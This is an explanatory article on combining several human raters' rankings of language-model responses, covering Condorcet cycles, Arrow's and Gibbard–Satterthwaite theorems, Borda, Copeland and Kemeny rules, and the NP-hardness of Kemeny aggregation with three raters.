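# Combining rankings from several human raters when there are more than two options

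## Why is combining rankings harder with three options than with two?

Rank aggregation combines several people's rankings of the same items into one result. The items may be candidates for an office, dishes in a cooking contest, or answers from a language model. In the last case, a developer collects several answers to one prompt and asks a group of people to rank them from best to worst. The people disagree, but the developer still needs a single ranking, or a single best answer, to train the model on. Here, a rater is a person who ranks the answers (a voter in the study of elections, an annotator or labeler in machine learning), and a response is one of the answers. An aggregation rule is any procedure that takes all the raters' rankings and returns one ranking, one winner, or one probability distribution over the responses.

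The study of such rules is called social choice theory. Ramon Llull proposed settling elections by majority votes on pairs of candidates in the thirteenth century, and Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet developed rival methods in the decades before the French Revolution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Condorcet also discovered the problem that researchers have studied ever since, which arises once there are at least three options.

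### Two options

Suppose eleven raters compare two responses, A and B, and seven of them prefer A. Hardly anyone would object to calling A the group's choice. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that this intuition has a firm basis. Majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions:

- It gives an answer (A, B or a tie) for every possible combination of votes.
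- It treats all raters alike, so that two raters could exchange votes without changing the result. This is anonymity.
- It treats both options alike, so that if every rater reversed their vote, the result would reverse too. This is neutrality.
- It responds to support. If a rater switches to A, the result never moves away from A, and a tie becomes a win for A. This is positive responsiveness.

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives a short argument for majority rule when the number of raters is odd. Suppose eleven raters choose between two responses, and a rule picks the one with four supporters over the one with seven. The rule treats all raters alike and both responses alike, so it must pick the four-supporter response in every 7–4 split. Now suppose three of the seven switch to the winning response. That response now has seven supporters, so the rule must reject it.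 Gaining support has made it lose, which positive responsiveness forbids. A rule that declared every 7–4 split a tie would fail for much the same reason.

Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives examples of rules that break one of the conditions. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity, requiring two-thirds support for one particular option breaks neutrality, and declaring no winner without unanimity breaks positive responsiveness. Sometimes there is a good reason to break a condition, as when a criminal court deliberately favours acquittal. But someone comparing two responses to a prompt usually has no such reason, and then majority rule is the only rule May's theorem allows.

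### A third option

May thought that his result also helped with more than two options. He argued that if we know which option a group prefers in each pair, we can work out its choice from any larger set, so the general problem reduces to the case of two. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's reply that this would be correct only if the group's pairwise preferences were transitive, meaning that a group which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This is a mild assumption for a single sensible person, but it can fail for a group, as a small example shows.

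Let the same eleven raters rank three responses, A, B and C. The full set of their rankings is a profile:

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

We compare each pair of responses by counting the raters who prefer each one. For A and B, the groups of five and two prefer A, so A wins seven to four. The majority margin for a pair is the number of raters who prefer the first response minus the number who prefer the second.

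| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| B against C | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| C against A | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With three options, a majority can prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A, which is called a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) reproduces Condorcet's own example, in which sixty voters preferred A to B by 33–27, B to C by 42–18, and C to A by 35–25.

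Each rater in the example has a clear first, second and third choice, but the votes form a cycle because a different set of raters makes up each majority. The five raters who rank A first, B second and C third are in the majority for A over B and for B over C, but they are outvoted by the raters who prefer C to A. The other two groups also win two votes and lose one, so no rater agrees with all three results. A cycle cannot occur with two options because there is only one vote.

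A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. When one exists, it is an obvious candidate for the group's choice. This example has no Condorcet winner. Six of the eleven raters prefer C to A, seven prefer A to B, and nine prefer B to C, so whichever response the developer picks, a majority would have preferred another.

Voting in rounds does not help, because whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the first vote is between A and B and the winner faces C, C wins. If the first vote is between B and C and the winner faces A, A wins. If the first vote is between C and A and the winner faces B, B wins.

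The cycle can also disappear if just one rater swaps their two least favoured responses. Suppose one of the four raters with the ranking B, C, A had instead written B, A, C. Then A would beat C by 6–5 and B by 7–4, so the majority preferences would form a clear ranking, with A as the Condorcet winner and B second.

May's conditions also give little guidance with more than two options because, as Arrow observed, many methods then satisfy all of them, including counting first places and adding up points for rank positions. In the example, counting first places would select A, which five of the eleven raters rank first, although six prefer C to A. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, also with a majority cycle, in which three well-known rules each put a different option first.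 One rule awards points by position, another eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and the third discards the narrowest majority. The trouble extends beyond majority voting. Arrow proved that every rule for three or more options breaks at least one of a short list of reasonable requirements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

### A right order or a fair compromise

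Which rule to prefer depends partly on what the ranking is for. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) contrast two views in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. In the first, some options really are better than others, regardless of what anyone thinks, and each vote is a noisy estimate of their quality. The task is to recover the correct order. In the second, people want different things, and the task is to find an outcome that serves them as well as possible as a group. Young writes that Condorcet and his contemporaries took the first view, while most modern social choice theory is based on the second.

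With two options, there is no need to choose between correcting raters' errors and finding a fair compromise, because both aims lead to majority rule. Young considers a hundred voters who each independently judge correctly 60% of the time and who split 55–45. That split is about 58 times more probable if the majority is right than if the minority is. For seven raters against four, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3.4, which is weaker evidence for the majority. Majority rule is also the better compromise if everyone has about as much at stake, since siding with the seven disappoints four people instead of seven.

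With three options, the aims can conflict. If the raters are fallible judges of one true order, the 6–5 majority for C over A is very weak evidence (a factor of 1.5 on Young's assumptions), and the 9–2 vote for B over C, with a factor of about 17, should count for far more. Overruling the six may then be the best way to get the order right, even by their own standards. But if the raters want different things, the six have made no mistake that the other votes could correct, and overruling them denies six people what they want, which has to be justified. Young shows that one method can serve both aims under suitable conditions, but this has to be established for a particular method rather than assumed, as it can be with two options.

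Evidence from real raters gives some support to both views. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on pairs where a rater had called one response much better. The sample is small, and people may change their minds for good reasons, but when raters contradict nearly a third of their earlier judgments, those judgments are at least partly noise. A 6–5 majority among such raters might well change if they voted again.

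*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowd raters in the preference dataset MultiPref. On 2,885 items, each pool was unanimous, but the two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. This disagreement seems to reflect more than carelessness, but the evidence is not conclusive. A small pool can agree by accident, and experts may notice mistakes that the crowd misses, in which case one pool is wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists other sources of disagreement, including ambiguous wording and real differences of value. In practice, it is hard to tell these causes apart from the votes alone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) acknowledges this problem, though it argues that many differences between raters are not errors.

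### How developers use preference data

The main use of such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models after they have learned to predict text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Raters see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one; if they rank more than two, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that assigns a single score to any response to any prompt. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

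To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance. Training fits the scores by maximum likelihood, adjusting them to make the choices in the data as probable as possible (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

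If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. To match the 7–4 vote in the eleven-rater example exactly, A's score must be 0.56 higher than B's. To match the 9–2 vote, B's must be 1.50 higher than C's. A's score is then 2.06 higher than C's, which implies that about 89% of raters prefer A to C, but only five of the eleven (45%) do. No set of scores fits all three votes, so the fitted model must misstate at least one of them. If the three scores are distinct, it must also reverse at least one majority.

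Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume there is one true reward function, which human choices reflect apart from noise. In theory, then, these methods aim to recover that function, not to reconcile different values. But when the choices come from people with different values, fitting one reward model still combines them in some way, so the developers have adopted an aggregation rule without choosing one.

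### How preference data differ from an election

Two centuries of work on voting need adapting before they apply to ratings of model responses. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two settings. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and the theory usually assumes that every voter ranks all of them. A prompt has unlimited possible responses, and raters see only a sample. Each rater judges a small part of that sample, each response reaches only a few raters, and nothing ensures that those raters resemble the people who will use the model.

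The number of raters per prompt can be very small. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the public dataset HelpSteer2 used five annotators, and its first version gave only the mean of their scores; a later version added the individual annotations. A mean in the middle of the scale does not show whether the raters were all lukewarm or sharply divided.

The output also differs, since an election needs a winner, whereas a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, to prompts that were not in the data. Halpern and colleagues add that the scores must extend from the sampled raters to a wider population, and that even good scores are only a means to getting the trained model to behave well. Dai and Fleisig see no clear counterpart here to the requirement that a majority's first choice should win, and they consider strategic voting less of a worry than in elections.

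Sparse data can also hide the problem. The eleven raters each ranked all three responses, which is more than a typical preference dataset contains. If the developer had collected votes only on A against B and on B against C, the results would have been 7–4 and 9–2. Those results fit the ranking A, B, C, and the developer could not have seen from them that most of the raters preferred C to A.

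## Why does no voting rule meet every reasonable demand?

If the developer had collected all three votes, they would have seen the cycle, but the votes would not have shown how to resolve it. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could resolve such cycles acceptably. Earlier writers had proposed particular methods and studied their faults. Arrow instead listed the conditions a good method should meet and proved that no method meets them all.

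### Arrow's theorem

The theorem concerns rules that combine the rankings of a finite number of raters into one overall ranking. If there are at least three responses, no rule meets all five of these conditions, given here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
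- **Unanimity.** If every rater prefers A to B, the result places A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each rater orders A and B. If no rater changes their mind about that pair, moving C up or down their rankings makes no difference.
- **No dictator.** There is no rater whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.

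Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except social ordering, which it breaks whenever there is a cycle.

The eleven-rater example helps show why the conditions conflict. Nine raters, the groups of five and four, prefer B to C. Suppose a rule always follows these nine when they agree, so it ranks B above C. Wherever the rule then places A, a minority overrules everyone else. If it ranks A above C, the five prevail over the other six, because only the five prefer A to C. If it doesn't, A must rank below B, and the four prevail over the other seven, because only the four prefer B to A.

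Under independence, the result for A and C can depend only on how each rater orders those two. So if the five get A above C here, they get it in every profile where they prefer A to C and the other six disagree. They can also decide other pairs. Suppose the five rank the options A, C, B, and the six put C first. The five get A above C, and everyone ranks C above B, so A must come out above B, whatever the six think of A and B. Repeating this step shows that the five can decide every pair.

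Any group of two or more raters that always gets its way contains a smaller group that also always gets its way. By unanimity, all eleven raters together are such a group. Repeatedly narrowing to the smaller group eventually leaves one rater who always gets their way, which makes that rater a dictator.

Avoiding this impossibility requires giving up a condition. Unrestricted domain is unnecessary if the raters are known to judge along a single scale. Suppose they disagree only about length, and each likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length. Then nobody ranks the middle-length response last. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle with an odd number of such raters. In the example, each response is somebody's last choice, so no single scale fits. Relaxing social ordering helps less. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be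 transitive but ties need not be, every rule that meets the other conditions gives each member of some group a veto.

Few people want to abandon unanimity or accept a dictator, so independence is the condition left to give up. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that when combining human feedback, avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires letting the order of responses A and B depend partly on other responses.

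Independence has some appeal for a developer because C is just one more sample from the model, and it seems odd for generating it to change whether A is better than B. But the philosophical case for the condition is weaker than its fame suggests. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the vote, whose ranking should not affect the choice among the survivors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no voter in that example changes their preferences, whereas the condition compares profiles in which preferences differ. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 US presidential election, the condition would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the order of Al Gore and George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

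### Three rules, three results

Plurality counts first places. The Borda count gives a response one point for every response a rater places below it, so with three responses a first place earns two points and a second place one. The Copeland rule counts how many other responses each one beats by majority. On the eleven-rater example, they disagree:

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
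| Plurality (first places) | 5 | 4 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Borda (points) | 12 | 13 | 8 | B, A, C |
| Copeland (majority wins) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |

Borda's choice of B depends on C. If the developer deletes C, A beats B 7–4 under all three rules. A also beats B under Borda if C stays but the four raters who ranked the options B, C, A move C to the bottom. A then leads B by 16 points to 13, even though no rater has changed their order of A and B.

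Plurality has a similar weakness. If two of the five raters who rank A first move C to the top, A falls to three first places and B, with four, overtakes it. Copeland breaks independence too. If one of the four raters moves C to the bottom, that single swap removes the cycle and turns the three-way tie into a clear win for A.

Since all three rules break independence, the choice among them depends on other properties. One is whether the rule always elects a Condorcet winner. Another is reinforcement, which means that if two groups of raters would each choose B, the merged group should also choose B. A developer who collects rankings in batches would presumably want reinforcement.

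| Rule | Unanimity | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Reinforcement | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Yes, except for some ties | No | Yes | No |
| Borda | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority vote on each pair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but may give a cycle |

Plurality can choose an option that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other option. If the two raters who put C first had ranked B second instead of A, A would lose to both B and C by 6–5 but still have the most first places. Grossi retells a case from the Roman Senate, where Pliny wanted to acquit the freedmen of a dead consul while other senators wanted to banish or execute them. The usual sequence of votes would have led to banishment, which a strong majority preferred to acquittal. Pliny, who was presiding, called for a plurality vote, which favoured acquittal.

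The Borda count can fail to select a response that most raters rank first. Suppose one of the two raters who favour C switches to the ranking A, B, C and the other to B, C, A. Now six of the eleven raters rank A first, so A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins the Borda count by 16 points to 12.

Copeland violates reinforcement when three raters join the original eleven, two with the ranking B, A, C and one with A, B, C. B ties for first place among the eleven and wins outright among the three, but among all fourteen, A beats both B and C by 8–6, so Copeland elects A.

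No rule that treats all raters equally and all options equally can avoid this conflict. In 1975, Peyton Young proved that any such rule with full reinforcement must be a scoring rule, which awards fixed points for each position. Grossi notes that every scoring rule sometimes fails to pick the Condorcet winner. A developer therefore has to decide whether agreement between batches or agreement with majorities matters more.

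### The case for Borda

Borda suits someone looking for a compromise. B is the first or second choice of nine of the eleven raters, and its average position is 1.82, against 1.91 for A and 2.27 for C. A response's Borda score is the number of pairwise votes it wins, and B wins nine against C and four against A. Copeland ignores the margins, so it treats the 6–5 vote for C over A the same as the 9–2 vote for B over C.

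Borda is usually criticised for favouring bland options. Suppose every rater ranks a fourth response, D, second. Four raters rank A, D, B, C; four rank B, D, C, A; and three rank C, D, A, B. D is nobody's favourite, but it wins with 22 points, and the runner-up, B, has 16. Copeland would also elect D, because D beats every other response by majority. Unlike Copeland, however, Borda can let an acceptable second choice defeat a response that a majority ranks first. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much better the majority thinks its favourite is, which a ranking does not record directly.

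Maskin (2024) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that Arrow's condition is too strict because it forbids using information a ranking may contain about how strongly a rater prefers one option to another. If a rater places C between B and A, an observer who knew nothing to distinguish the options in advance should expect a larger gap in value between B and A than if they were ranked next to each other, since the gap between best and worst is larger than the gap between best and middle.

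Maskin accepts that independence has a good purpose, stopping spoilers. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins on first-place votes although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich. Maskin's modified condition allows the order of two options to depend only on how each voter orders them and how many other options the voter places between them. This still stops Rubio from acting as a spoiler, because his supporters place Kasich directly above Trump whether they rank Rubio first or last, so moving Rubio cannot change the order of the other two.

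In the eleven-rater example, the modified condition permits the weighting that makes B the winner. The four raters who prefer B to A put C between them, so Borda gives each of those preferences a weight of two. The seven who prefer A to B rank the two next to each other, so each of their preferences gets a weight of one. B therefore leads by 8 to 7, which matches the one-point gap between the Borda scores of 13 and 12.

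Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that meets the modified condition together with several milder ones. The argument is short for profiles that contain only the example's three rankings. If a third of the raters hold each ranking, the three responses are symmetrical. If A ranked above B, then B would have to rank above C and C above A, which is a cycle, so all three must tie. In that tie, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B. Under the modified condition, the order of A and B in these profiles can depend only on how many raters prefer A, so A ranks above B only if that share exceeds two-thirds. In the example the share is seven elevenths, or 64%, so B wins.

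This is a good argument for Borda, but it depends on more than the modified condition. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that also meet that condition, treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, respect unanimity and respond to support, yet are far from Borda. Maskin excludes such rules with a weak form of reinforcement, which requires that if several groups each arrive at the same complete ranking, its top option also wins when they merge. This requirement is mild, and Copeland and the Kemeny method meet it too, but Maskin's proof depends on it. The proof also assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to finite groups by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the result too much.

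Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence differently. Combining their version with five widely accepted conditions leads them to Split Cycle, a rule that discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. In the example, it discards the 6–5 vote for C over A, leaving A undefeated. The two ways of weakening independence therefore produce different winners from the same eleven rankings. Choosing between them depends on whether the number of responses a rater places between two others measures how strongly the rater prefers one to the other.

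When the options are responses from a language model, a larger gap in points may not mean that raters have a stronger preference. Samples from one model for one prompt fit Maskin's assumption fairly well before anyone reads them, but models often produce near-copies. Suppose a second version of C is added, and every rater places it directly below the original. B's lead over A grows from one point to five, and C overtakes A, although no rater's preferences have become stronger. A developer who noticed the duplicate would have no reason to infer that they had.

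### Raters who misreport

Borda also gives raters a reason to lie about their preferences. In the example, B wins, although two raters ranked the options C, A, B. If both submit A, C, B instead, A wins with 14 points to B's 13 and C's 6. The two raters then get their second choice instead of their last, and they lose little by ranking C lower because it was already far behind.

The five raters who prefer A could also make A win if two or three of them falsely ranked B last, but they would have to coordinate. If all five did it, C would win with 13 points, and they would get the response they like least. When critics pointed out that voters could manipulate his method, Borda is said to have replied that he intended it for honest people.

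A voting rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that, when at least three options can win, a rule that always selects a single winner from rankings is strategyproof only if one rater dictates the winner.

Raters of model responses may also care about the outcome, for instance if they want a model to repeat their political views. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this case mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater has a personal reward function but can answer comparisons as if they had a different one. The developer wants the model that gives raters the highest average reward. The researchers prove that raters can manipulate two existing methods for learning from diverse raters. With one of these methods,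 a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no rater cares about.

Preventing manipulation completely can also greatly reduce the average reward. Using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward. Suppose each of eleven raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to everyone else, and all of them value one further response at 0.99. Drawing a rater at random and using their favourite is strategyproof, because no rater can do better than name their true favourite. But the average reward is then 1/11, or about 0.09, while the shared second choice would have given 0.99.

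The researchers propose a method that tolerates a small incentive to lie. It estimates a reward function for each labeler separately, takes the median weight that labelers give to each feature, and picks a model that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. One person's exaggeration can shift an average a long way but has limited effect on a median. With d features and n comparisons from each labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The loss in average reward is at most of the order of

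√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible models.

This protection needs a lot of data because of the second term. Going from 10 labelers to 100 makes that term ten times larger unless each labeler also supplies a hundred times as many comparisons, and in ordinary preference datasets each person judges only a small share of the responses. The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives a reason to doubt this: a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm.

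The practical effect of strategic rating is less clear. Dai and Fleisig cite work on a simpler task, sorting items into two classes, in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change a trained model substantially. That is reassuring for a pool of thousands, but in a pool of eleven, 10% is only about one person.

### When the output is a score or a distribution

A reward model produces scores, but those scores also rank the responses. If a developer computes the scores from raters' rankings alone, Arrow's theorem applies, and the resulting ranking must break one of its conditions.

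The conditions a voting rule should meet can change when the goal is to produce scores. Dai and Fleisig suggest ignoring differences below a chosen margin, and they restate the requirement to elect a Condorcet winner in terms of the average strength of people's preferences. The restated requirement suits a reward model better, but it is no longer a majority principle, because a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

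Changing what raters submit does more to avoid Arrow's theorem than changing what the rule produces. If raters give grades such as "good" or "poor", ordering responses by their median grade satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions restated for grades. This works only if raters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if their standards may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

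A rule can also return a probability for each response, which suits a language model that samples its answers. Picking a rater at random and using their top choice would give A a probability of 5/11, B 4/11 and C 2/11. No fixed person is a dictator and nobody gains by lying, but the 1/k bound still applies. Other lotteries partly avoid this limitation, but raters can sometimes gain by lying.

All these theorems describe worst cases. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that such results don't account for which preferences are common in real data, and can rule out methods that would work well on that data. Arrow's theorem implies that majority voting must fail on some profile, but not how often, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how many real profiles contain a cycle.

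## What is Kemeny aggregation, and how hard is it to compute?

When the raters' majority preferences form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that disagrees with the raters as little as possible. The usual measure of disagreement is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The rankings A > B > C and A > C > B have a distance of 1, because they differ only on B and C. The rankings A > B > C and C > B > A differ on all three pairs, so their distance is 3.

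The Kemeny ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings. Three responses have only six possible orders, so the eleven-rater example is easy to work out in full:

| Possible result | Distance to A, B, C (5 raters) | Distance to B, C, A (4 raters) | Distance to C, A, B (2 raters) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
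| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 21 |

Kemeny's rule therefore chooses A, B, C. Five raters agree with it completely, and the other six each disagree on two pairs. Borda's ranking of B, A, C comes third under Kemeny's rule.

### Overruling the weakest majority

These totals follow from the majority margins. Four raters prefer B to A, two prefer C to B and five prefer A to C, so a ranking that agreed with the majority on every pair would have a total of 4 + 2 + 5 = 11. No ranking can do this, because the majority preferences form a cycle. Each time a ranking goes against a majority, it disagrees with the larger group instead of the smaller one, so the total rises by the majority margin. The ranking A, B, C goes against only the 6–5 vote for C over A, which adds 1. B, C, A goes against only the 7–4 vote for A over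 B, which adds 3, and C, A, B goes against only the 9–2 vote for B over C, which adds 7.

In general, let n(x, y) be the number of raters who prefer x to y, and m(x, y) the majority margin of x over y. For any ranking,

total distance = Σ min(n(x, y), n(y, x)) + Σ m(x, y),

where the first sum runs over all pairs and the second only over the majorities for x over y that the ranking reverses. The first sum is the same for every ranking, so only the second matters.

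Finding a Kemeny ranking can be restated as a graph problem. The graph has an arrow from x to y whenever a majority prefers x to y, weighted by the margin. A Kemeny ranking corresponds to a set of arrows with the smallest total weight that can be reversed to leave no cycles. Computer scientists call finding this set the minimum feedback arc set problem. If the graph has only one cycle, among three responses, reversing its weakest arrow solves the problem. With more responses, cycles can share arrows, and one fairly strong arrow may have less weight than the several weak ones that would otherwise need reversing.

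### Why these axioms lead to Kemeny

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, avoided the conflict between reinforcement and always electing a Condorcet winner by applying reinforcement to whole rankings instead of winners. If two groups of raters produce the same ranking, the merged group must produce it too. If the groups have several tied rankings, the merged group must keep exactly the ones they share.

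Young and Levenglick's version of the Condorcet property also concerns rankings. If a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking may place y directly above x. If x and y tie and are adjacent in a winning ranking, swapping them must give another winning ranking. Kemeny's rule meets this condition because swapping two neighbours affects no other pair, so a ranking with neighbours in the wrong order can always be improved. A Condorcet winner therefore always comes first. They proved that Kemeny's is the only rule that satisfies this property, reinforcement and neutrality.

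The eleven-rater example shows how these conditions determine an answer. The raters can be split into two groups. The first has two raters with each of the three rankings, which form a symmetrical cycle. The Condorcet property leaves only A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B as possible results, and under a rule that treats all raters and all responses alike, the three must tie. The second group has the other five raters, three with the ranking A, B, C and two with B, C, A. Here A beats B by 3–2, A beats C by 3–2 and B beats C by 5–0, so the Condorcet property allows only A, B, C. This is the only ranking that appears in both groups' results, so by reinforcement it is the result for all eleven raters.

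Reinforcement can still fail when two groups agree only on the winner. Suppose sixteen more raters arrive, six with the ranking A, C, B, five with C, B, A and five with B, A, C. Their Kemeny ranking is A, C, B, so they put A first, as the original group does. But among all 27 raters, B beats both A and C by 14–13, so the merged group puts B first. A developer who combines batches can rely on Kemeny to preserve their shared result only when the batches agree on the whole order.

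Kemeny also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Arrow's theorem requires, but it satisfies a weaker condition called local independence. Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* defines this to mean that deleting the response in first or last place must not change the order of the others. In the example, deleting C leaves A above B, and deleting A leaves B above C. But deleting B, in the middle, reverses A and C, because six of the eleven raters prefer C to A. Young showed that a slightly weaker version of Arrow's condition is enough to characterise the method.

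Kemeny aggregation's sensitivity to near-copies is a more practical weakness when ranking model responses. Suppose the model produces three more versions of C, and every rater places them directly below the original. Keeping A first now means overruling four 6–5 majorities, whose margins total 4. Overruling the 7–4 majority for A over B means overruling a margin of only 3, so the Kemeny ranking becomes B, then the four versions of C, then A. A drops from first place to last, although no rater has changed their ranking of the original responses.

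Raters can also manipulate Kemeny aggregation. The four raters who rank the options B, C, A get their last choice, A. If all four falsely place C above B, C beats both A and B by 6–5 and wins, which gives them their second choice.

### From many raters to three

Six totals are quick to work out by hand, but the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of responses. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. If a method could always find one in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, it could be adapted to solve thousands of other problems within a bound of the same kind. Nobody has such a method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

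The proof uses the link to the feedback arc set problem, which researchers already knew was hard. For any directed graph, one can construct a set of rankings whose margins reproduce it, so a fast way to find Kemeny rankings would also solve the feedback arc set problem. But the number of raters in this construction grows with the number of items, so the proof left open whether the problem is easy with only a few raters.

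Computing a Kemeny ranking is easy with two raters, because either rater's own ranking is optimal. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is hard for four raters and every larger even number, and asked whether it is also hard for three. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why hardness was more difficult to prove for odd numbers. An even number of raters can tie on a pair of options, which leaves that pair without an arrow in the graph and makes it easier to encode other problems in the graph. An odd number of raters can't tie, so every pair has an arrow. Noga Alon and Vincent Conitzer separately proved in 2006 that feedback arc set stays hard on such graphs, but a proof for a small panel also has to show that a few raters can produce the graph.

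In *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017), Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues examined how few raters could produce the graphs used in existing hardness proofs. They found that seven raters are enough for a slight variant of Conitzer's construction. Adding two raters with exactly opposite rankings leaves every margin unchanged, so hardness for seven raters implies hardness for every larger odd number, leaving only the cases of three and five raters open.

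Peters settled both in July 2026 by proving hardness for three raters. The construction came from GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model running in a mode that encourages it to use many subagents. Peters had been asking language models about five raters for some time, with little success. He gave this model the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, told it to avoid an approach he considered a dead end, and had a proof for five raters after about six and three-quarter hours. He then gave it that proof and some notes by Claude Fable 5 and asked for a proof for three raters, which took roughly four more hours. Peters simplified the construction with help from both models. The final proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

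### How the three-rater proof works

The proof starts from MAX CUT, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a network of points joined by lines, the goal is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Peters shows how to turn any network into rankings by three raters, so that the lowest possible Kemeny total determines the maximum number of lines between the groups.

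Each point becomes six items, A to F, which the three raters rank as follows:

- A, E, F, B, C, D
- B, D, F, A, C, E
- C, D, E, A, B, F

Each pair splits 2–1. The majorities follow alphabetical order except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Exactly two of the 720 possible orders are optimal, and each overrules three majorities. The order ABCDEF represents putting the point on the left, and DAEBFC represents putting it on the right.

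Peters replaces each of the six items with a block of M items, where M is very large, so that an optimal ranking must use one of these two orders for each point. Ordering one more pair of blocks wrongly then adds M² disagreements, more than any change elsewhere could remove. The blocks for different points have a fixed order, and changing it would also add too many disagreements.

Each line becomes two further items. One rater places them among the blocks for one endpoint, another among the blocks for the other endpoint, and the third among the blocks for the point whose number is halfway between the two. An optimal ranking always places each item among the blocks for one of the endpoints. One item adds M less to the Kemeny total if at least one endpoint is on the left, and the other adds M less if at least one is on the right. A line with an endpoint on each side gets both reductions, while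 a line with both endpoints on the same side gets only one, so each additional cut line lowers the total by M. The order of the line items among themselves changes the total by less than M altogether, so the lowest total still has the most cut lines, and finding it would solve MAX CUT.

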